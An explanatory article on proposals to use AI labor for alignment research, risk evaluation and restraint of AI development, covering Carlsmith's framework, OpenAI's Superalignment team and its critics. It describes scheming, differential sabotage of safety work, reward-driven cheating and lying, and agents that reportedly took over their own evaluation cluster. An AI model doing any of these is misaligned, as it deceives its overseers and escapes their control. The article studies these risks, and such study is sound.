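# Using AI labor for safety research, risk assessment and restraint of AI development

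## What it means to use AI labor for AI safety

Using AI labor for AI safety means giving AI systems a large share of the work that makes AI development less dangerous. AI labor is cognitive work that AI systems do in place of people or alongside them, such as reading papers, writing code and running experiments. Proposed uses in safety include research on making AI systems behave as intended, measuring their risks, and work on the agreements and checks that companies and states might use to slow development. Supporters see AI systems as a growing workforce that developers could assign to safety work. Critics doubt that systems capable enough to help much would be safe to use, or that people could check what they produce.

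*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, in Times Higher Education, describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents (programs that carry out a task through many steps of their own choosing) produced 936 studies over 12 weeks. Mostly, one agent handled each study, from literature review to publication. People picked the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on rigor and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89 percent of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers. This is an early preprint, but it suggests that AI labor is already plentiful and fairly careful, while people still supply most of the new ideas.

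Alignment is the problem of giving an AI system the motives its developers intend. "Motive" here means whatever inside the system steers its choices, and doesn't imply consciousness. Developers cannot write motives in directly. They train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and the model may develop different aims from the ones they intended. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

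Most of this work aims to prevent loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. In the extreme case, humanity would lose its power over its own future. Christiano sees a small version of such a loss in the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their own evaluation. He thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, though the agents lacked the ambition to take over fully and did not treat humans as obstacles.

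Scheming is the strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. A scheming AI system would behave well while observed and wait for a chance to act on that objective, so its record of good behavior would be weak evidence that it is safe. This possibility is a risk in any plan to entrust AI systems with safety work.

### A frontier, a range and three levers

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) offers a deliberately simple model that places AI systems on a single scale of power. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could develop and deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep its frontier within its safety range.

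Carlsmith identifies three "security factors" that act on these two quantities. Safety progress extends the range, for instance through better ways of shaping an AI's motives. Risk evaluation estimates where the frontier and the edge of the range lie and forecasts where the next round of development will put them. Capability restraint slows, steers or stops development so that the frontier does not cross the edge. It includes caution by a single company, treaties, limits on computing power and public pressure.

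Carlsmith compares loss of control to patches of slime in a dark cave that release poison gas when touched. An expedition through the cave has a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety research), a weak flashlight for finding it (risk assessment), and the option of standing still until the lamp has melted it (restraint of AI development). The comparison shows how much the three depend on one another. A strong lamp is of little use if the party cannot see the slime, and they must also be able to stop walking for a good flashlight to help much.

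Carlsmith counts two outcomes as not failing. In "victory", people avoid loss of control and gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In "costly non-failure", they avoid loss of control but give up some of those benefits, perhaps by never building superintelligent agents. In this model, restraint can therefore allow more time for safety progress or serve as the last resort if that progress does not come.

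Nobody knows how hard the technical problem is, and no policy can change that underlying fact. What people can change is how well they would cope with each level of difficulty. In Carlsmith's framing, the overall chance of avoiding failure adds up over the possible versions of the problem:

P(avoiding failure) = sum over all versions of P(facing that version) × P(avoiding failure on that version)

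Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60 percent chance the problem is easy, in which case civilization succeeds 95 percent of the time, and a 40 percent chance it is hard, in which case civilization succeeds 20 percent of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.57 + 0.08, or 65 percent. Perfect performance in the easy case would add 3 percentage points, while raising success in the hard case from 20 to 40 percent would add 8. Whether it is better to work on the hard case depends on how much effort each improvement takes. Carlsmith warns against planning only for the worst case, but he objects equally to plans that amount to giving up if the problem proves hard.

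In practice, AI development involves many companies and states, each with its own frontier and range. A careful developer gains little if a careless rival exceeds its range first, and the fear of being overtaken pushes each developer to accept more risk. But they also share published alignment research, common tests, norms, and outside enforcement. Carlsmith adds "backdrop capacity" as a catch-all for a civilization's general health, including the quality of its institutions and public debate, which indirectly affects all three levers.

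Carlsmith grants that the model leaves out a lot. Capability has many dimensions, so a system can be superhuman at programming and poor at judging people. Safety comes in degrees, and several systems that are each safe alone may be dangerous together. A wide safety range also does not guarantee safe conduct, since a developer that knows how to build a system safely can still build it carelessly. The single scale helps keep track of what each proposal is supposed to achieve, but it cannot be used to locate the end of any actual safety range.

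### What the labor could be used for

The most developed example is in safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments with little human help. Each agent took one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and then revised the method using its scores on public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures under study, largely preserved the target's general ability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight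 hours each, did worse. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can already measure, so the result does not carry over to alignment problems that nobody can score reliably.

The same line of work includes a tool for risk evaluation, Petri, which automatically audits a model's behavior over many turns of conversation. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists it among the tools that measure failures like deception. Chen and colleagues used Petri to check whether their fixes held up outside the benchmarks the agents had trained against. AI labor thus helped to test a remedy that other AI labor had produced, which fits Carlsmith's remark that making systems safe and finding out whether they are safe are closely tied.

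There are more proposals than working tools for using AI labor to restrain AI development. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests automated negotiation between AI companies and between nations. For example, an AI system might search through thousands of possible agreements to slow development and find one that each side prefers to a race.

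### Two feedback loops

AI labor can feed back into AI development along two paths. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do part of the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do a larger part of the next round. There are signs that this loop is speeding up. In the newsletter *AI #193*, thezvi quotes an amended share-offering document in which Anthropic warns investors that it may soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This warning is about what may happen soon and does not measure current progress. Christiano also expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research.

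The safety loop starts when developers put systems they can already use safely to work on the three levers. Better alignment methods extend the safety range, better evaluation measures by how much, and restraint keeps the frontier inside it in the meantime. Developers can then safely use a stronger system, whose labor strengthens the levers further. Carlsmith calls this project "AI for AI safety". For it to succeed, the safety loop must outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

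As a toy example, suppose the frontier advances four units a year and the edge of the safety range advances three. A developer that starts two units inside the range will reach the edge after two years. To stay inside, it can use AI labor to raise the growth of the range to four units a year, or it can slow the frontier to three. Unlike the first option, restraint works even when safety research has stalled.

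The two loops require much the same skills, so it is hard to speed up only one. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical alignment research, which designs and runs experiments, from conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, and from direct work on making a particular system more aligned. Automating empirical research requires abilities that overlap very heavily with those needed to automate capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt concludes that the two will arrive together without a special push for the empirical work. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a clear signal of progress. If he is right, better research agents alone will not give the safety loop a lead. A lead would have to come from how companies divide the labor, from progress in conceptual research, or from restraint.

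### Limits, motives and the useful-but-safe window

Safety progress can take two forms. A developer can limit what an AI system is able to do by running it without internet access, having monitors review its actions, and securing outside computers against attack. The developer can also shape the system's motives so that it would not misuse an opportunity if it had one. Limits can protect people from a system with bad motives for as long as they hold. Shaping motives becomes necessary once a system is capable enough to get around any limits that people can set.

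People rely on both approaches with one another, and probably more on limits than they notice. Carlsmith suggests that our everyday comfort with human motives owes much to the limits society places on any single person, and that history gives little reason to think people routinely turn down power within their reach. Motives are also harder to test. An outside team can attack a monitoring system to see whether it breaks, but nobody can safely run an experiment in which an AI really could take over, which is the case that matters most for judging its motives. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as a central difficulty of relying on an AI's motives at all.

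The distinction is needed to define the useful-but-safe window, which Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot". A level of AI capability falls in the window if it meets two conditions:

- AI systems at that level can greatly strengthen the three levers.
- They cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures that people have in place.

Countermeasures are human efforts, such as security and monitoring, that limit what a misaligned AI could achieve. The second condition therefore concerns a system's ability, and a system with bad motives can still meet it. Elicitation means getting a system to use its full ability on a task. Better elicitation lets weaker systems do useful work, which lowers the bottom edge of the window, and stronger countermeasures raise the top edge. One of the main disputes is whether any real level of capability meets both conditions.

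### From a minimal aligned system to three levers

The plan to have AI systems do alignment research is older than Carlsmith's model. In *Alignment MVP*, Jan Leike (2022), then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system just aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align stronger ones. He borrowed the idea of a minimal viable product from business, where it means the simplest version that is good enough to use. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet, or have to reveal everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful.

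Leike's case rested on the claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than coming up with one. A model might generate a million alignment proposals, and people, perhaps with help from other AI systems they trust, would pick out the best. Funders could then speed up alignment research by buying computing power, at a time when the field was short of talented researchers. Leike acknowledged that a system that speeds up AI progress more than alignment progress might be very similar in design. He answered that machine learning research would probably become automated in any case, so work on the minimal system would not change the overall pace. That answer does not settle whether alignment research or other AI research would be automated first, which determines which one gets ahead.

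OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the aim of building a system aligned enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It would use AI systems to help people judge work that they find hard to judge, then automate the search for problematic behavior and for problematic patterns inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

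The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gave a harsher account, based on half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20 percent. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* figure of about 1 to 2 percent. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team did publish experiments in which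 a weaker model supervised a stronger one. It never had the resources to try the plan at the scale OpenAI had announced, so its end is better evidence about the company's priorities than about whether automated alignment research can work.

Leike later moved to Anthropic, and others continued to treat his minimal system as a milestone. In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says automating alignment is urgent because alignment may need a great deal of labor quickly, while human researchers are few and slow. Carlsmith also joined Anthropic at some point, as he notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he says he speaks only for himself.

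Carlsmith's main change to Leike and OpenAI's older plan was to use AI labor for more than safety progress. He also wanted it for risk evaluation and restraint, including the negotiation, monitoring and enforcement that a global pause in AI development would need. An AI system that never made an alignment discovery could still be valuable if it helped governments detect a forbidden training run. But he was unsure how much AI labor by itself would help with restraint if states could already pause AI development and lacked only the political will.

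## The case for directing AI labor at safety, risk evaluation and restraint

Carlsmith bases his case on the idea that it would be strange to leave safety research to people alone if AI systems are about to do an enormous amount of research. Much of his argument is about speed. He defends any strategy that relies heavily on AI labor to deal with the alignment problem and does not wait for people to make radical progress on it first.

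### Why human labor may fall behind

Carlsmith expects the capabilities loop to speed up AI progress enormously. When he wrote this in 2025, it was mostly a forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the people's. But an hour of agent time is not worth an hour of a researcher's time, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these figures suggest. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes required human help at least once. Carlsmith seems right that the loop speeds up AI progress, but the size of the speedup is much less clear.

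Carlsmith also expects safety work to fall behind capabilities work if only people do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers. If AI agents add the equivalent of 9,000 people to capabilities and nobody to safety, the safety share of the work drops from 10 percent to 1 percent without anyone deciding to cut it. He limits this claim to the harder versions of the alignment problem. If the problem is easy, 100 people might still solve it in time.

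If AI development paused for long enough, human researchers could catch up without AI help. Carlsmith thinks restraint is extremely important even if AI systems can do alignment research, but he doubts that the world could sustain a global pause for long. Recent events partly support his doubt. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it also placed extra security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed. So one company can briefly stop one kind of work, but much of the effort then moves elsewhere, and a global pause would have to prevent this everywhere for years.

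Carlsmith concludes from these premises that anyone who wants to rely only on restraint, or only on human alignment research, carries a large burden of proof. Refusing AI labor now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available, though he adds that it is also the most dangerous. He accepts that humanity may eventually have to give it up, but he doesn't think the existing objections justify doing so before anyone has made an extremely serious attempt to automate alignment research well.

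The premises of this argument imply that safety work may need AI labor, but not that AI systems can do the work safely. Someone could accept them all and still put all their effort into securing a pause, however hard that would be. Carlsmith prefers AI labor because he is fairly optimistic about automated alignment research and fairly pessimistic about long pauses. A reader with the opposite expectations would have good reason to choose the pause.

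### Five steps through the window

Carlsmith describes the rough shape of a strategy built around the useful-but-safe window. Each step depends on something that may not hold:

1. Reach the window, or create it. This presupposes that such a range exists, and it may take heavy spending on security and monitoring beforehand.
2. Stay there for as long as possible. Developers would have to hold back at the moment when their systems could drive very rapid progress, and they would have to know that they were in the window.
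3. Get the AI systems to use their safety-relevant abilities in full. People would need to be able to tell whether they were getting a system's best work.
4. Do a great deal of safety work with them. Companies and governments would have to give this work enough computing power and attention.
5. Come out better placed. Carlsmith only says "hopefully" here. The gains would have to be large enough for people to build stronger systems safely, or to keep holding back from building them.

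The second step raises the question of when to slow down. If the world can tolerate only so much delay, Carlsmith sees a reason to use it during the window, when AI labor could take advantage of the extra time. An earlier pause would leave most of the work to people, and a later one would mean working with systems that could already take over.

But he is not sure that the total amount of possible delay is fixed. Early restraint could make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have practiced coordinating and built some of the mechanisms for it. He also thinks people are right to distrust developers who race toward danger while promising to stop at the last second. However, a developer that stops advancing its most capable models also stops getting better AI labor for safety work, which slows the safety loop.

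The window may also open at different levels for different jobs. For example, systems might be able to help rivals coordinate before they can do good alignment research. Developers could then start on some parts of the fourth step well before others.

### Many small improvements

Some earlier thinking about AI safety centered on a "pivotal act", a single action that people would use an AI system to perform to drastically improve the situation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, wrote of a powerful system that carries out one pivotal feat of superhuman engineering. Carlsmith thinks this focus can mislead, because very many people and AI systems could make the world safer through very many separate, undramatic actions. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credits the underlying point to Christiano.

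AI systems already do some safety work. They grade other models' outputs during training, label parts of neural networks for researchers who study how the networks work, and check models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Later systems might write software with a mathematical proof of its security, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to break into other computers. They might also develop cheap tests for new diseases or watch for AI systems operating without permission. Carlsmith considers forecasting especially promising because forecasts can eventually be checked against events, which gives developers a clear signal for training the system and judging its work.

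Using AI for small jobs requires less trust. A system that patches software can work with far less freedom than one that is supposed to transform the world in a single step, so people could start using it earlier and under tighter limits. But small improvements do little about a careless rival that ignores them, so some of the improvements would have to strengthen restraint.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related proposal in 2023 that he calls "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized and democratic, and he wants to speed up technologies with those qualities relative to harmful ones. Carlsmith's proposal is narrower, because it asks how AI labor can strengthen the three levers, while Buterin's covers all kinds of technology and problems as different as Covid and authoritarian government. A faster vaccine would count for Buterin whoever developed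 it, but it matters to Carlsmith's project only if AI labor helped to produce it and it closes off a way for a rogue AI to attack. Carlsmith describes a refusal to use AI labor for safety as "reverse d/acc", because the dangerous parts of the economy would speed up and the protective parts would not.

### Cotra's plan for "crunch time"

Ajeya Cotra described a version of the plan with a deadline in an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in February 2026. At the time of the interview, she was a senior advisor at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research. She has since moved to METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own.

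Crunch time begins when AI systems have automated all or nearly all AI research at a leading company. Progress expected to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. The systems might not be very dangerous at the start of this period, but their successors soon would be. Cotra wants developers to move as much AI labor as they can from building stronger systems to protecting people from those systems. A leading company has little selfish reason to do this alone, because a rival could catch up. She hopes clear public evidence of what was happening would push companies and governments to coordinate.

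Cotra accepts that it sounds crazy to expect AI to solve the problems it creates, but she thinks people have often done something similar. When criminals got cars, the police got them too. Computers made hacking possible, but they also let defenders search for weaknesses automatically. Cotra acknowledges that society may have perhaps a year to respond to AI, less time than it had with cars. Even so, she is fairly optimistic that each generation of AI systems could help people control and align the next one.

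Cotra puts alignment first on her list of uses for AI labor because the others depend on it. AI systems that are good at finding security flaws could find and patch them in power grids and weapons systems before attackers did. Others could help people detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment faster. She also wants AI to help people find out what is true and reach compromises, including on questions that might otherwise lead to conflict between the United States and China.

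The plan works only if the period when AI is useful but still safe lasts at least six months to a year, and if people notice it approaching. If a system went from moderately capable to vastly superhuman in a few days, there would be no time to redirect anything. Cotra also worries that the first systems to automate AI research might be poor at almost everything else. Her friends in machine learning already get far more from AI than she does in her own work on strategy and grants. Such systems could still help with much safety research, because it resembles machine learning, and developers could use them to build the missing skills. Some work will not go much faster however many copies of a system developers run, since a hard theoretical problem may need several insights in a row and diplomats will still have to meet.

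Wiblin asked why the world shouldn't simply pause at that point. Cotra would like it to slow down so much that a change that might have taken one year takes ten or twenty. She would rather see capabilities rise gradually during that time than stop for ten years and then jump. In her view, the plan specifies what people should do with that time, which a pause alone does not. It also allows options between a full stop and a full race, because developers can move any share of their AI labor to protective work. OpenAI similarly concluded from its August restrictions that debates about the pace of AI should also cover what to do with the computing power that new controls free up.

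Cotra thinks people should start now on preparations that take a long time and will be hard for AI to speed up later. These include stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, and making the public familiar with the idea of a US-Chinese treaty to slow AI, since leaders may take years to treat one as a real option. Governments also need to start using AI themselves, or regulators will be much slower than the companies they oversee. Funders may have to spend on computing power much of what they now spend on salaries, and they could buy chips or shares in chip companies in case prices soar.

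She also wants much better warning. Companies would publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they were releasing a product, and disclose the most worrying cases of misbehavior by their own models. They would also report how much of their code AI systems both write and review. That share matters because progress can go only so fast while people have to approve everything.

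There may be less time for these preparations than Cotra expected. In 2025 she thought AI systems would probably outperform the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. Anthropic now considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including in AI itself, as soon as early 2027. This is a different and less demanding milestone, and Anthropic is not predicting that its systems will reach it by then. But if crunch time comes near that date, stockpiles and treaties will have to be ready in months.

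### Speeding up particular tools

Cotra's worry about AI's uneven skills suggests that people should start early on the tools they will need most. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for this in Forethought's article on AI tools. They favor tools that help people understand what is coming, coordinate, or address specific dangers, for example through automated alignment research or pandemic detection.

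Companies will build many of these tools anyway once they can sell them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept this, but they argue that getting an important tool even a few months earlier could matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly. Suppose a dangerous ability arrives in June and the tool that protects against it is due in August. If early work brings the tool forward by three months, it will arrive in May, before the danger does.

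They suggest four ways to gain that time:

- Collect examples of good work and build tests that score the task, so that developers can train systems on it.
- Build software around existing models that makes them better at the task, even if the next model makes that software obsolete.
- Persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for the task.
- Remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as a poor interface or a lack of trust among the people who would use it.

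A small group can start on most of this work without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology often requires agreement among rivals. The proposal therefore appeals to people who doubt that restraint will come soon. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already focus on it. The proposal is weaker where nobody knows how to score good work. Collecting examples of sound philosophical reasoning or successful treaties is much harder than checking whether a program runs, so early effort may help least with the tools that developers are also likely to neglect.

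### What the companies say they will do

Cotra finds some version of this plan in the public safety statements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three expect AI systems to do more of the safety work as the systems improve, though Wiblin notes that none has said what share of its AI labor it would redirect.

OpenAI's plan is the most explicit about automating research. The company says that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and argues that such a system could also work on alignment and help build defenses against dangerous AI. It admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, in which AI systems improve their successors with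 little human help, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. It promises to slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough.

At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers of faster AI progress and called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI is building the AI labor that Carlsmith wants to use for safety, while its chief scientist is asking for more of the restraint that Carlsmith thinks will be hard to get.

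In its research on automated alignment researchers, Anthropic says that automation is becoming more important so that safety research can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, sets more specific goals. Anthropic has already built an automated system that attacks its safeguards against biological weapons misuse. It compared the system's attacks with those from its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Across 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran this test itself, on a task where success is fairly easy to recognize, but the result is an example of AI labor doing safety work faster than people.

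According to its roadmap, Anthropic wants AI systems to investigate possible cyberattacks with little or no human involvement by January 2027. It also wants them to search records of its own AI development for threats from staff, outside attackers and the AI models themselves. Anthropic also promises to publish either a proposal for how governments could influence the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against publishing one. Its goals for AI labor that have deadlines are thus mostly about security and monitoring. Anthropic dropped its alignment goal in October while it considers which goals would work best.

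Google DeepMind has been less specific in its recent public updates. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, still direct readers to a 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for its overall vision. The *Google Deepmind* entry in a directory of AI safety research lists automated alignment research as the work of an engineering group at the company. It also lists work on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge what other AI systems have done.

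### Carlsmith's three main objections

Carlsmith has practical worries about all this, including whether the useful abilities will arrive in time and whether companies will commit enough resources. But he names three objections that would threaten the approach even if everyone tried hard:

- Evaluation failures: people may be unable to judge AI systems' safety work well enough to get good work out of them.
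- Differential sabotage: AI systems that want power may deliberately do worse work on safety than on other tasks, because they don't want safety efforts to succeed.
- Dangerous rogue options: any AI system capable enough to help much, and with enough freedom to do so, may also be able to disempower humanity, so people would need to have made real progress on alignment before using it.

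## The case that human progress or a halt must come first

Some critics think Carlsmith's plan puts the steps in the wrong order. They expect AI systems to be too weak or too dangerous to help much with alignment until people have already made large progress on it. Carlsmith treats this as the main alternative to his view. The critics disagree with each other about what should happen instead of relying on AI labor.

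- On the human-first view, ordinary researchers must make the progress, and AI labor becomes useful only afterwards.
- On the enhancement-first view, even the best researchers alive today probably can't do it, so humanity should first make some people much smarter.
- On the halt-first view, the world should stop building more powerful AI whether or not anyone has a plan for solving alignment later.

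A human-first plan could work without a halt if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. Human enhancement would probably take so long that it would require a sustained global pause.

### The ordering error

*The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024), an argument about the risk of human extinction from AI, calls the plan to have AI systems help align their successors "iterative alignment". It says the plan has an "ordering error", because people would need to solve alignment before they could use AI systems safely and effectively.

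Suppose AI systems do the equivalent of decades of human alignment research. People then have to find out whether the results are correct, mistaken or deliberately misleading. Trusting the systems would be reasonable only if someone had already aligned them, so progress can go only as fast as people can check and understand the work. Leahy and colleagues compare the checkers to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. They accept that checking may be faster than doing the research, but still expect it to take years for any single breakthrough.

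Their deeper complaint is that the plan "never pays the cost of alignment". In the plan, the AI systems start out untrustworthy and end up trustworthy, but nobody has explained which step changes them.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research had a similar suspicion and worried about an unintentional "shell game". Carlsmith's milestone is an AI system that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. The reader asked which alignment work had to be finished before that milestone and which could wait. That research includes judging whether all the pieces add up to a workable plan, so the system would seem to need the kind of long-term planning that makes AI dangerous. Carlsmith replied that critics could assume a system that makes and pursues long-term plans and is ready to work without human checks, and he didn't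 think this would change his analysis much. But that assumption makes the milestone harder to reach and leaves more alignment work to do beforehand.

Another critic considers a case where alignment requires N hours of difficult human thought and people want a safe AI system to do that much thinking in less than 20 years. The critic claims that, for some value of N, building such a system would itself take at least N hours of difficult human thought, so AI labor would save nothing on the hardest part of the problem. The obvious reply is Leike's point that checking an idea is often easier than coming up with one. The claim about N is believable only if alignment is an exception, which the critic would have to show.

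### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most prominent group to hold the enhancement-first view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI didn't always hold this view; Carlsmith cites its 2017 fundraising update as an example of a strategy built on using AI for a pivotal act.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky says he thinks ordinary human science could overcome all the difficulties with 100 years and unlimited retries. As an example of what those years might provide, he points to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a fairly complicated function called a sigmoid to process signals. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, worked much better.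 Yudkowsky suspects that alignment has similarly simple solutions, but that people will have to make their first critical attempt without knowing them.

By early 2024 the institute's leaders had gone further. According to a statement that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They thought it should instead enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. This position rules out the human-first plan as well as Carlsmith's.

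The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion about superintelligent AI. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" covers how ready AI companies are to align superintelligence and whether people could just direct AI to solve the problem for them. The chapter's title fairly clearly reflects their low opinion of the field's methods.

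The 2024 statement was about who should do alignment research, whereas the book's title is a claim about building superintelligence at all. The policy is not much different, since the enhancement plan already required the world to hold off on superintelligence for a long time.

People who share the institute's view sometimes present the case against AI help as a dilemma. If an AI system is extremely good at steering the world toward its goals, people survive only if those goals are compatible with their survival, so someone must already have aligned it. If it isn't, nobody will work out how to use it to align a system that will later become much smarter than people. The second half of the argument is weaker because it assumes that a system must be able to take over the world before it can contribute usefully to alignment. Carlsmith denies this when he proposes a useful-but-safe window.

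Carlsmith has also directly criticized one of the book's central arguments in his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He still thinks developers can control the motives and options of AI systems well enough to use their labor on a very large scale.

### Making people smarter first

People might become smarter in several ways. Whole brain emulation would scan a person's brain in great detail and run a working copy on a computer. Brain-computer interfaces would connect a living brain to a machine, and biological treatments might improve the brain itself.

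All these routes are attractive because they start with a human being. Carlsmith grants that an enhanced person might have human-like values by default, whereas developers would have to find a way to put such values into an AI system. This is the best argument for waiting. If the main reason not to trust an AI that does alignment research is that nobody knows its values, it makes sense to look for a researcher whose values are more familiar.

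But familiar motives may not be enough, because an enhanced person might escape many of the limits society places on ordinary people. Even a brain emulation that began with ordinary human values would be in a very unusual position if it could copy itself thousands of times.

Carlsmith supports careful and ethical work on human enhancement, but he worries that waiting for it would take more restraint than the world can manage if AI is advancing quickly. He also argues that anyone who believes large numbers of AIs, each as good at research as the top human experts, still couldn't solve alignment needs to explain why enhanced people would do better. When someone in an online discussion asked how augmented humans would solve it, Yudkowsky reportedly answered that this was for them to work out, and that if they needed his help they hadn't been augmented enough.

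This answer is partly fair, because nobody can list in advance the ideas that a smarter person would have. But it is much like the AI plan that Leahy and colleagues object to, which also relies on a more capable researcher to fill in the missing part. The enhancement plan is stronger only if enhanced people would be easier to trust than AI.

The two plans may also depend on each other. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could speed up enhancement by helping to map the connections between brain cells, improve brain scanning and plan animal experiments. Someone who would never let an AI system work on alignment might still let it do neuroscience, where experiments can test its results.

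### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research makes a different argument for restraint. The commenter thinks capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, for two reasons. First, people can ultimately measure capabilities by fairly objective signs, such as how much money AI earns or, later, how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but they can assess alignment only with human judgment, which may be faulty. Second, if a new way of making AI more capable fails, the developer can try again, but a failure to align a sufficiently powerful system may be permanent.

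The commenter calls this a "logical risk". It may be a fact, like a mathematical fact, that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, and if so, no amount of work on automated alignment research would change it. There is no agreed way to estimate how likely this is, so the people who worry about it least will push ahead fastest. The commenter sees no way to stop them except through laws and social pressure.

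Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed. He thinks it's very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate, and he expects laws and norms to be important for restraining the least cautious developers. But he had already said that restraint would matter even if automated alignment research worked, so his agreement doesn't commit him to giving up on AI labor.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a researcher who works with the Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, develops the point about measurement. It describes three hypothetical ways to train an AI system to make money. Developers could reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, then a real trading account, and finally a whole company, by any legal means. Each successive test measures what the developers want more directly but carries more financial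 and legal risk. The risk rises gradually, though, and even a reckless company could learn from the last test and carry on.

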